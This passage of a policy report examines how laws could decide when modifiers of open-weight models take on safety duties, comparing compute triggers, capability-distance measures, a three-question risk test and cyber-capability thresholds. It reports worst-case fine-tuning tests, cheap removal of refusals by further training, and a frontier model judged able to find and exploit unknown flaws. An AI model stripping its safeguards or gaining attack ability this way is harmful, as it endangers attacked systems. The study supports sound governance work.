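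The headline figure compares several tries with one. That comparison is fair for an attacker studying a copy of a program on a private machine, who can retry after every failure. It is less relevant to an attack on a live system that locks accounts after a few wrong passwords, where the attacker may get only one chance.

More recent work with stronger models has also produced gains without training. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes software that runs several copies of an open model in parallel to exploit vulnerabilities. On ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working attack, the system substantially improved the scores of open GLM models and did better than proprietary models for the same cost.

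A person who builds this kind of software around an open model uses no training compute, so no compute trigger could cover them. A capability trigger could, but only if the law applied it to the whole system, including the tools and the number of attempts. A law that applied only to people who change the weights would not cover them under either trigger.

### Narrow skills and the limits of the base model

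The gains from fine-tuning are often narrow. Qwen3-32B did much better on capture-the-flag challenges after Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned it, but its success rate varied widely with difficulty. It solved 82% of the high-school challenges, 13.5% of the university ones and 17.5% of those from professional competitions. The professional set has only 40 challenges, so the improvement there, from 5% to 17.5%, means the model solved five more. Before fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter model had done worse on that set than the 14-billion-parameter one, which suggests that chance has a large effect on results from so few challenges.

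Training in one skill may also do little for another. Zhuo and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model that another team had already fine-tuned for software engineering. It averaged 12.7% on the security challenges, compared with 23.2% for a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The two had different starting points, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the software training improved security skills. If that holds more widely, most coding agents are less worrying than their benchmark scores might suggest, and a trigger based on general agentic ability would cover many harmless ones.

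The agent in *SkyRL-Agent*, however, trained only on software tasks and still improved at using a command line, researching questions and operating websites. A long cyberattack would need general skills like these. Software training may therefore make a model more persistent and better with tools without teaching it how to break into systems.

A modifier also depends heavily on what the original developer has built. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* attributes the wide spread of scores on ExploitGym to differences in the underlying models' reasoning and planning ability, even though its own software improved the results. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar point about reasoning training in an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on a benchmark of difficult science questions, while o1, probably the same model with extra training and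 more time to think, scored 77%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the original compute. The same amount of additional pre-training would have made almost no difference, but reasoning training works only when the base model is already strong.

If the base model limits what fine-tuning can achieve, most of the dangerous ability comes from the original developer's large training run, and a high compute threshold at least identifies the right models to monitor. This argument is weaker for models like Qwen3-32B, which fell below the systemic-risk threshold from the start. Reinforcement learning can also take substantial compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used a fifth as much compute on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero as on pre-training its base model. An outside developer who used the same proportion would be more than halfway to the EU limit.

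### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most thorough evidence against gains in cyberattack skill from little compute comes from OpenAI. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company studied how dangerous a determined modifier could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model as that attacker would, using OpenAI's best internal reinforcement learning methods.

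For cybersecurity, the model trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from high-school, university and unclassified sets, using a command line and a web browser. The professional-level challenges were kept for the final test. The model was also tested on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, where it had to chain several steps together to complete an attack.

The fine-tuned model did slightly better on the professional challenges, but within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, which the company had judged well short of its "High" risk level for cybersecurity. Without hints, none of the models completed any of the simulated attacks. The researchers also tried having the model imitate a stronger one and using a scaffold that chose among several possible next moves, but no method added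 more than four percentage points. Retries helped slowly, and they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

Wallace and colleagues think gpt-oss had little left to gain from this sort of training. OpenAI had already put it through extensive reinforcement learning, and most of its failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. Browsing helped in only 4% of attempts, and in 74% the model did not use the browser.

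The gains in biology were larger. Part of the rise in scores came from the model no longer refusing to answer, since further training can remove a model's safeguards with little compute. The rest came from better use of the browser and from greater ability. On a set of outside tests, the fine-tuned model scored about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model, but the study describes its methods and weaknesses in some detail.

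The training set was small and included no real-world zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. The scaffolds were simple, and the researchers acknowledge that more elaborate ones have worked better elsewhere. The researchers also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with those models.

By contrast, Yang and colleagues nearly doubled a large model's score by fine-tuning it a year later. One likely reason is that their base model had more room to improve. Before fine-tuning, it was well behind other open models on CyberGym, while gpt-oss had already had most of the relevant training. They also trained on real vulnerabilities, while OpenAI used competition puzzles. The two teams measured different things, too. CyberGym tests whether an agent can trigger a flaw that someone has already described, which is useful to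 both attackers and defenders but is only one step in an attack. It doesn't test whether the agent could find its own way through a network, which is where gpt-oss failed completely.

Repeating OpenAI's study on a current model would help settle the question. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that, as far as its authors know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported such fine-tuning tests before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls these tests a necessary step. For now, the only published worst-case result is for a model from August 2025, and the open models people fine-tune today are considerably stronger.

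## Triggers based on change from the original model

The test in the European Commission's guidelines is whether a modification has significantly changed a model, but the only number they give for this test is an amount of compute. A law could instead base the trigger on a comparison between the modified model and the original. Researchers have developed two ways to make this comparison. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, measure the abilities of both models and calculate a distance between them. Williams and colleagues ask three questions about what the modifier changed and what it has reason to believe about the result.

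### A profile of abilities

Pacchiardi and colleagues see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so they propose measuring how far its behaviour has changed and letting policymakers set the cut-off. Changes that don't affect the model's outputs, such as converting its files to another format, would not count. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, which published it as outside advice and not as the Commission's position.

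Their preferred measure is a capability profile, a short list of scores for broad abilities. The method comes from a companion study. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, started from a list of 14 cognitive abilities and kept the four they thought most relevant to general-purpose models:

- attention and search: focusing on relevant information and finding items that meet given criteria
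- comprehension and compositional expression: understanding language and putting ideas into words
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction: generalising from examples and learning from instructions
- quantitative and logical reasoning: working with numbers and applying rules to reach a conclusion

The ADeLe test set contains more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model uses a written rubric to rate how much of each ability a question demands. The model being tested then answers the questions. To score it on reasoning, testers group the questions by how much reasoning they demand, drop any that demand more of another ability, and calculate the model's success rate at each level. Its score is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

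Burden and colleagues also propose calibrating the scale against people, so that about one person in 1,000 could do a task at level 3 and one in 10,000 a task at level 4. On that scale, a gain of 0.3 would let a model do tasks that only half as many people can do.

### Total change and largest change

The original and modified models each now have four scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider two main ways of turning the differences into a single number. The L1 distance adds up the changes in all the domains, ignoring whether each is a rise or a fall:

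d₁ = Σ |modified score − original score|

The maximum distance, which mathematicians call the Chebyshev distance, takes only the largest single change:

d∞ = max |modified score − original score|

An example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose one modifier trains a model on a wide mix of extra text and improves it by 0.3 in every domain. Another trains the same model as an agent for narrow work, which improves it by 0.6 in reasoning and 0.1 in search.

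| | Broad tune | Narrow agentic tune |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Comprehension and expression | +0.3 | 0 |
| Conceptualisation and learning | +0.3 | 0 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| L1 distance | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Maximum distance | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Only the broad tune counts as a new model under an L1 threshold of 1.0, while only the narrow one does under a maximum-distance threshold of 0.5. Their straight-line distances from the original model are almost equal, at 0.60 and 0.61.

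The invented numbers are realistic in size. Burden and colleagues report average scores of 4.13 and 4.40 for two Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. The broad tune therefore improves a model about as much as more than doubling its size does.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend the L1 distance because it takes every domain into account and makes successive changes easy to add up. They accept that a capability profile will overlook a model that has improved only at a few specific tasks, because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of things they can do. This is a reasonable way to decide when a modified general-purpose model becomes a new one, which is what the Joint Research Centre asked them. But it is a poor basis for safety duties, since a model that has become much better at one dangerous task may still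 have a profile close to the original's.

A broad average can easily hide a large difference in one skill. *TIDE* (2026), which breaks benchmark results down by skill, compares GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects. Their overall scores were one percentage point apart, but on questions about anatomical structure the gap was 19 points.

A regulator could set a threshold for each distance and apply duties to any model that exceeded either one. This would cover both of the hypothetical fine-tuned models, but it would also cover a larger number of harmless modifications.

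Agentic training can also change a model broadly. OpenAI's o1, which is probably GPT-4o with extra reasoning training, averaged 5.33 on this scale, while GPT-4o averaged 3.90. Over four domains, that is an L1 distance of roughly 5.7, far above the invented threshold. Nobody has published such a comparison for DeepSWE, so we don't know whether a cheaper run like that would also move the whole profile.

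### Losses that count as gains

Neither distance shows whether a change made the model better or worse. Suppose a hobbyist quantises a model, storing its weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine, and it gets worse by 0.3 in every domain. Its L1 distance is 1.2, the same as for the broad tune that improved the model, so the hobbyist would owe the same duties as the modifier who made that tune.

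A trigger that counts change in either direction would often capture modifications that reduce capability. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect quantisation and pruning, which removes parts of the network, to reduce performance in most cases, and they stress that removing skills from a model is much easier than adding them. A modifier who deliberately deleted knowledge about weapons could meet the trigger by making the model safer.

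One remedy is to count only the improvements. The broad tune would still score 1.2 and the narrow one 0.7, while the compressed copy would score zero. Researchers who study unwanted behaviour already track the direction of change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares each fine-tuned model with its own starting point on the same prompts and records whether each type of bad behaviour became more or less common. It also records changes in ability and in willingness to answer, so that a model doesn't look better behaved merely because it has become less competent.

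But some losses do matter. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) documents a fine-tuned model whose rate of recommending urgent medical care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. A capability profile might miss this change, because the model could still know the right advice without giving it. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding scores for a model's propensities (what it tends to do, rather than what it can do), but leave this to later work.

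### Several modifiers in a row

Distance triggers, like the EU's compute threshold, can miss a large change made in small steps by different modifiers. If three modifiers in turn each add 0.2 in all four domains, each makes an L1 change of 0.8, which is under a threshold of 1.0. The final model is 2.4 away from the original, but none of the modifiers has incurred any duty.

Measuring from the first model in the chain closes this gap, but the second modifier would then cross the threshold, at 1.6, by making the same change as the first, and would be held responsible for someone else's work.

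If modifiers published their L1 distances, an authority could add them up along a family tree without retesting every model, as long as all the changes went in the same direction. Maximum distances can't be combined this way. Either method needs a record of who modified what, and many open derivatives have none beyond the name of the base model on a hub page.

### What the four domains leave out

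None of the four domains specifically covers cyberattacks. The closest item on the longer list is planning, sequential decision-making and acting, which Burden and colleagues left out of their four. The 20 benchmarks whose results they plot include law-school admission questions, date arithmetic and medical calculations, but none involves breaking into a computer system. Gains on hacking puzzles like those of Zhuo and colleagues therefore have no obvious place in the profile.

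Pacchiardi and colleagues treat tools and scaffolds as parts of the surrounding system, not of the model. Under that definition, a modifier who leaves the weights alone and writes better software around the model hasn't changed the model. Burden and colleagues are more open to testing a model together with its tools, provided that testers fix the tools in advance and use the same ones for every model. That condition is hard to meet for agents, since the modifier often trains the model for its own particular tools.

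Narrow training may make a model excellent at one task but worse at most others. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that such a model might no longer count as general-purpose. A specialised attack agent that had lost its other abilities could therefore fall outside the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

A regulator could add a cyber domain, since the rating method also works for new questions. This would fix the coverage problem, but the distance would still measure only change. A trigger based on change alone would treat a weak model that gains 0.6 as a more serious case than a strong model that gains 0.1, even though the weak model may remain harmless and the smaller gain may be enough to make the strong model dangerous.

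### Agreement on individual answers

Two models can have identical profiles and still disagree about most questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore describe a second measure, which compares the models' answers one question at a time. It comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), a study of what happens when one AI model grades or trains another. They found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

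Their measure is Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It takes the agreement between two models on a multiple-choice test, subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance, and divides the result by the most that could have been left over:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

To get the observed agreement, c_obs, testers multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add these products up for each question and take the average over all N questions:

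c_obs = (1/N) × Σ over questions, Σ over options, p₁(option) × p₂(option)

The chance agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has k options, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, it is:

c_exp = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁) × (1 − p̄₂) / (k − 1)

The first term covers agreement on right answers, and the second covers agreement on wrong ones. A result of 1 means full agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative number means less agreement than chance.

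A simpler version of κ, for models that report only their chosen answer, treats that answer as having a probability of 1. Suppose the original model gets 60% of four-option questions right, the modified model gets 70% right, and they choose the same option 73% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.46, so κ is (0.73 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.5. Under this approach, the modified model would count as new if κ fell below some threshold.

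The version of κ that uses probabilities can be zero even when a model is compared with an exact copy of itself. Suppose a model always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong answers 0.1. Its observed agreement with the copy is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and chance agreement is also 0.52, so κ is zero. A regulator with a fixed threshold would conclude that the untouched copy was a new model. To avoid this, the regulator would have to compare the modified model's score with the score the original gets against itself.

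Answer-by-answer comparison is more sensitive to narrow changes than a profile, and a regulator could target a particular subject by choosing the questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues still prefer the profile for general-purpose models, because covering everything such a model can do would take an impractical number of benchmarks. Answer-by-answer comparison is also hard to apply to agents, because an agent's work is a long series of commands with no fixed list of options to compare. Goel and colleagues suggest an extension for questions with a single exact answer, but Pacchiardi and colleagues say nobody has tested it, and it wouldn't help much with two agents that reach the same result by different routes.

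### Cheaper signs of change, and no threshold

Testing every modified model in this way would be a burden, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call moderate. They would like to replace the tests with quantities that a modifier can read off its own records, such as money spent, compute, the amount and variety of data, or the number of weights changed. Nobody knows how well any of these predicts a change in behaviour, so they set out a procedure for finding out:

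1. Choose one method of alteration and the quantities that describe it.
2. Design experiments that vary those quantities systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure the distance between the capability profiles before and after.
5. If the quantities predict the distance well enough, set a limit on them that matches the chosen distance threshold.

Researchers could test quantisation, for example, by compressing three older models, GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and measuring how much each model's profile changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe this experiment but did not run it.

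The procedure has to treat each method separately because some methods change a model more with the same resources. Low-rank adaptation, a popular method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, takes less compute than training the whole model, so a compute limit suited to full training would be too high for it. They think a regulator could handle this by studying the few methods that produce most modified models.

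The European Commission already uses a measure of this kind, with a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. The published results on security training suggest that compute would be a poor measure for step 5. Zhuo and colleagues got a large gain from very little compute, while OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss added almost nothing in cybersecurity. The amount of change seems to have depended more on the starting model and the training data than on compute.

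Pacchiardi and colleagues do not say how large a distance should count. They regard the threshold as a policy choice, and they lacked the data to show how many models each possible value would cover. They do say it must be high enough to ignore random variation, because even the same model answers differently from one run to the next. A legislature that adopted the method today would have to pick a number with little idea of how many modifiers it would affect.

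### Three questions instead of a distance

Williams and colleagues start from the risk a modification creates and do not try to measure the size of the change. Their test has three questions.

Under this proposal, a modifier has no duties unless the law already regulates the original model. This condition is meant to ensure that duties on modifiers reinforce the existing rules rather than extend them to models that nobody would otherwise supervise.

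Duties apply at once if the modifier has knowingly or intentionally altered the model's safeguards in a significant way, regardless of any change in the model's abilities. A suggested exemption might cover cases where the original developer has shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even with its safeguards removed.

*Does the modifier have any other reason to believe that the change could have made the risk unacceptable?* This is a backstop for modifications that leave the safeguards alone. Regulators could publish a list of warning signs, and Williams and colleagues offer three:

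- the original developer has explicitly warned that this kind of modification could be too risky
- the modified model is significantly more capable than the original at tasks that matter in high-risk domains
- the modification used a substantial amount of compute

Compute is thus one sign among several, and a modifier can come under the law without using much of it. The researchers suggest starting with a high figure, such as 10% of the compute threshold that brings original developers into the law. The resulting figure depends on which threshold a country uses. Ten per cent of the EU's threshold for general-purpose models is 10²² FLOP, which the DeepSWE run, at about 1.3 × 10²², would exceed. Ten per cent of the threshold for systemic-risk models is 10²⁴, about 77 times what DeepSWE used.

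A modifier that meets the test must register with an authority, naming the original model, the changes and the intended use. It must also show either that the changes don't raise the risk to an unacceptable level, or that it has dealt with the risk, for instance by adding safeguards or keeping the model in a restricted environment. A modifier that wants to publish the weights can't rely on a restricted environment or on safeguards that others can remove, so it would mostly have to show that the model isn't too dangerous in the first place.

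Williams and colleagues present this as one possible approach but do not recommend enacting it yet. They would first watch for actual harm from modified models.

### The invented models under the three questions

If the law covers the original model and neither modifier touched its safeguards, their duties depend on the third question. The broad tune improved the model a little at everything and used little compute, and the original developer gave no warning about it, so its modifier probably has no duties. That could change if the original model was already close to a dangerous level of capability, because a small general improvement might be enough to reach it.

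Whether the narrow tune shows the second warning sign depends on the kind of work it was trained to do. The sign is present if the modifier trained the model on hacking exercises and it became much better at finding security flaws, but not if the same gain of 0.6 in reasoning came from training an agent to reconcile company accounts. The distance between profiles would be the same in both cases.

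| Modified model | L1 distance above 1.0? | Maximum distance above 0.5? | Duties under the three questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad tune | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Narrow tune for security work | No | Yes | Probably |
| Narrow tune for accounting | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Compressed copy | Yes | No | Probably not |

The three questions give the most sensible results here because they cover what the modifier was trying to achieve. Someone who assembles hundreds of capture-the-flag challenges to train a model has good reason, before running any tests, to expect the model to get better at hacking. This makes the trigger less circular than one that depends on a measurement.

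The test also has gaps. If a law regulated only systemic-risk models, the test would end at its first question for a base model like Qwen3-32B, however dangerous an agent someone made from it. Williams and colleagues recognise elsewhere in their article that a large enough improvement could make a less advanced model unacceptably risky, but their test excludes such a model.

The word "knowingly" also creates a loophole. In some research, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. An agent builder who never checks whether the model still refuses dangerous requests can truthfully deny knowingly altering its safeguards, although a court might still find negligence if harm followed.

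### Staying within the original developer's safety case

Williams and colleagues also describe a trigger based on the original developer's safety case. A safety case always depends on conditions. The developer might argue, for example, that the model cannot carry out a network attack unaided, based on tests with certain tools and a certain amount of further training. The modifier's duties would begin when those conditions no longer held.

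The original developer would build in a buffer for the changes that people are likely to make, and would say in its licence or documentation roughly where the buffer ends. A modifier who stayed within the buffer could rely on the existing argument and would only have to explain why it still applied, while one who went beyond it would have to produce a new argument or add protections. The United States regulates food additives in a similar way. The maker of an additive with a legal limit has to give food producers directions that keep them within it.

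This arrangement assigns the most expensive work to the company best able to pay for it and gives small modifiers something definite to check. It also uses the right starting point, because the test is whether a particular argument about danger is still valid, not whether the model has changed in general.

Its weakness is that someone has to know in advance what a given amount of fine-tuning can do. The AI Act has a comparable idea for high-risk AI systems, where a change that the provider foresaw and assessed at the outset doesn't count as a substantial modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered extending this idea to general-purpose models. To use it, a developer would need a reliable upper limit on how far a given amount of training could shift the model's behaviour. They know of no technique that provides one and doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

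Developers can try worst-case fine-tuning themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Such evidence could support a buffer, though OpenAI's test shows only what one team achieved with the methods of August 2025. Better scaffolds or training data could invalidate the argument without any change to the published weights. Few modifiers could currently rely on such tests because they are still rare.

The original developer would also have a stake in the size of the buffer. A cautious company might make it so small that almost any modification would exceed it, which would shift the work to the modifiers. A company eager for wide adoption might claim a large buffer with little evidence. In either case an authority would have to review the claim, which is harder when the developer is abroad.

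### Minor and major changes in aviation and medicine

Other industries have long had rules for people who change an approved product, and Williams and colleagues draw on two of them. Aviation regulators treat a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on an aircraft's weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or operating characteristics. New wingtips that save fuel need a supplemental certificate, while a fundamental redesign, for example of the flight control software, may require an entirely new certificate.

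European and British medicines regulators also grade changes by risk. A company can make small adjustments to manufacturing or labelling and notify the regulator, but it needs prior approval for changes that could affect the drug's safety, quality or effectiveness. Makers of generic drugs, who copy someone else's product, must prove that their version is equivalent. In the United States, this includes having the same active ingredient, strength and dosage form. A similar rule for AI could require anyone who modifies a model to show that the new version still meets the safety benchmarks the original met.

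*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. The plan sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change and what results are acceptable. An update that meets those criteria needs no new application. If an update fails, the agency's guidance recommends that the manufacturer record the failure and not put the update into use. This resembles a safety case with a buffer, except that the manufacturer makes the updates itself.

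EU product law's definition of a substantial change fits AI agents better than a measure of overall distance from the original model. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), a change to a machine is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Compressing a model would clearly not count as a substantial change under this definition, but making an agent newly able to exploit software flaws would.

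The comparison has limits. Aviation engineers know which physical properties keep an aircraft in the air and can calculate how a new part affects them. AI researchers have no agreed list of properties to check, although refusals, cyber skill and the ability to work unaided would be plausible entries. These industries also have an approved original to compare against, backed by evidence that a regulator has examined. Most open-weight models have not been through such approval, so there may be no official baseline for judging a modification.

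### Uncertainty for small modifiers

The main objection to the three questions is that their key words are vague. A modifier has to decide whether a change to the safeguards was "significant" and whether the resulting risk could be "unacceptable". Williams and colleagues admit that this leaves the judgement to the modifier, but accept it for the sake of flexibility.

Legal uncertainty is harder on a graduate student than on Cursor, which can pay lawyers for an opinion. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank study, predicts that businesses will have particular trouble anticipating their duties for general-purpose and agentic systems, because the purpose and risk category of these systems are harder to determine. Legal scholarship has not settled how much change makes a new model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes definitions of both terms but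 leaves that question open.

A numerical distance would not remove this uncertainty. A student can calculate training compute with simple arithmetic, but finding an L1 distance means running thousands of questions through two models, and a result near the threshold could still leave doubt. The three questions may be easier for a small team to answer, since two of them concern facts it already knows: which model it started from and whether it set out to remove the safeguards.

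The vagueness also matters less when a developer can easily tell from the training goal whether the model might be dangerous, as with writing poetry or breaking into networks. DeepSWE is one of the hard cases in between. Its developers trained it for general software engineering, which overlaps with finding security flaws, and they had no evidence either way about its ability to attack systems.

A vague trigger is less of a problem for registration than for the duty to prove that a model's risk is acceptable, because a team in doubt can simply register. A legislature could apply the three questions to registration alone and let the authority decide which registered modifiers must supply proof. It could also publish clear exemptions, such as for compressed copies and models whose training data contained no security or weapons material. Agentica would probably still have had to register under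 such a rule, but it would have known this before it started training.

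## Triggers set at a fixed level of cyber or autonomous capability

A legal trigger can also depend only on what the modified model can do. Duties would start once the model could perform a specified task, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided, regardless of how much compute the modifier had used or how little the model had changed. AI companies have applied similar triggers to their own models since 2023. The EU's AI Act contains a version whose threshold moves as the best models improve, and a bill in the US Congress would ban systems with certain abilities.

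### The levels that companies set for themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a model at either level, and also while it develops a model at the Critical level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with the protections the company plans and those it recommends for the whole industry. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels that call for extra protection.

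The table gives the levels in shortened form. The Google DeepMind wording dates from September 2025.

| Company | Cyberattack | Autonomous research or sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024 |
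| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal | Fully automates AI research |
| Anthropic | No threshold in this policy | Replaces all its research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress; separately, could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
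| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026, adding "tracked capability levels" in some areas alongside its existing critical capability levels (Google DeepMind, 2025, updated post). The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the addition but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

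OpenAI has no threshold for autonomy in general. It treats "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out something like an entire cyberattack without human direction, as a subject for research because it considers its account of the danger too immature to support a formal threshold. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and give wide access to sensitive assets, so it depends partly on how people use a model. A modifier who publishes weights can't know whether anyone will use the model that way.

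Anthropic covers cyberattack in a separate document, written for California's SB 53, that it describes as a tiered system for evaluating models. OpenAI also has a second document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose top two cyber tiers closely follow the High and Critical levels. This framework applies to models that the law already covers, mostly because of their training compute. The company then uses its own capability levels to help decide what to do with those models.

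The companies' commitments cover their own models and are largely voluntary, although GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says such frameworks provided a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law whose duties would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It added that a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Agentic fine-tuning already makes some abilities much cheaper to add, so it would be reasonable to try a capability threshold on modifiers.

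### What would change if these levels bound modifiers

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra gives an idea of the work involved. By 7 August 2026, the company had concluded from early tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

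OpenAI then spent about three more weeks gathering evidence, which it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, a browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, and used two flaws that the software's maintainers didn't yet know about. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when a hardened browser opened a file, and combined several operating system flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

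OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the added protections, including stronger resistance to misuse and monitoring of all outside use of the model with tools. Reaching the level led to delays and conditions but didn't prevent the release.

A small modifier would struggle to produce this sort of evidence. Some of the levels would also need rewriting before anyone outside OpenAI could apply them. For example, one level depends on how much a model would help "every OpenAI researcher", which nobody at the Allen Institute can measure.

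Publishing the weights makes compliance harder still. OpenAI can limit who uses Astra's most advanced cyber features and monitor what they do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. A modifier can't control or monitor how others use a model they have downloaded. If a Critical rating required OpenAI to add safeguards, the same rating would probably require a team like Agentica to keep its weights private.

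The law would also have to say what happens when nobody knows whether a model has reached the level. OpenAI acted as soon as it couldn't rule out that its model had reached the level. If the same rule applied to modifiers, a team with no test results might owe the full duties. If an authority instead had to prove that the model had reached the level, the team would have a reason not to test it.

When OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses a model that was below the High level, it presumes that the new model needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. A legislature could let outside modifiers rely on the same presumption, provided that someone had tested the original model. The presumption would not protect someone who had trained the model for hacking.

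### Four ways to measure the level

A regulator that wanted a number could use a task time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. Testers first record how long human experts take on each task, then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is its time horizon (the task length at which that chance is 50%), and b controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. With a horizon of eight hours and b equal to 1, the model would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour ones. A law would have to specify the success rate as well as the time, because a model's horizon depends on the success rate used to measure it.

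*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025), a template for company safety policies from the evaluation group METR, sets a cyber tier at 50% success on attack challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The tier is meant to identify models that could carry out damaging attacks for no more than it would cost to hire people to do it. METR offers the text as an example and does not necessarily endorse it.

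Capture-the-flag exercises are cheaper to run and easy to score, so Zhuo and colleagues could compare many small models on them. But the exercises mostly test individual skills, and their designers made sure that each puzzle has a solution.

Simulated networks come closer to a real intrusion. Testers connect several vulnerable machines, and the agent has to break in, collect passwords or other credentials, and move from one machine to the next. A test can count only complete attacks or give credit for each stage. The worst-case version of gpt-oss failed this kind of test, which is evidence that the August 2025 model lacked the end-to-end ability that OpenAI's High level describes.

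The most direct test, CyberGym, uses real software. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3.5 succeeded on 58% of its tasks, more than the unmodified open models Kimi K2.7 and GLM 5.2. These strong results don't show that any of the three models has reached OpenAI's High level, because CyberGym covers only one step of an attack. They also can't be converted into METR's eight-hour measure without human completion times for the same tasks.

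Finding unknown flaws, as Astra did, is better evidence because the model can't have memorised the answer. But it makes a poor fixed test. Once the maintainers repair a flaw, the next model can't find it in the current version, so two modifiers tested a month apart would face different problems.

### The EU's moving level

EU law can already impose safety duties on a provider because of its model's capabilities. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities, but its provider can argue that it nevertheless poses no systemic risk.

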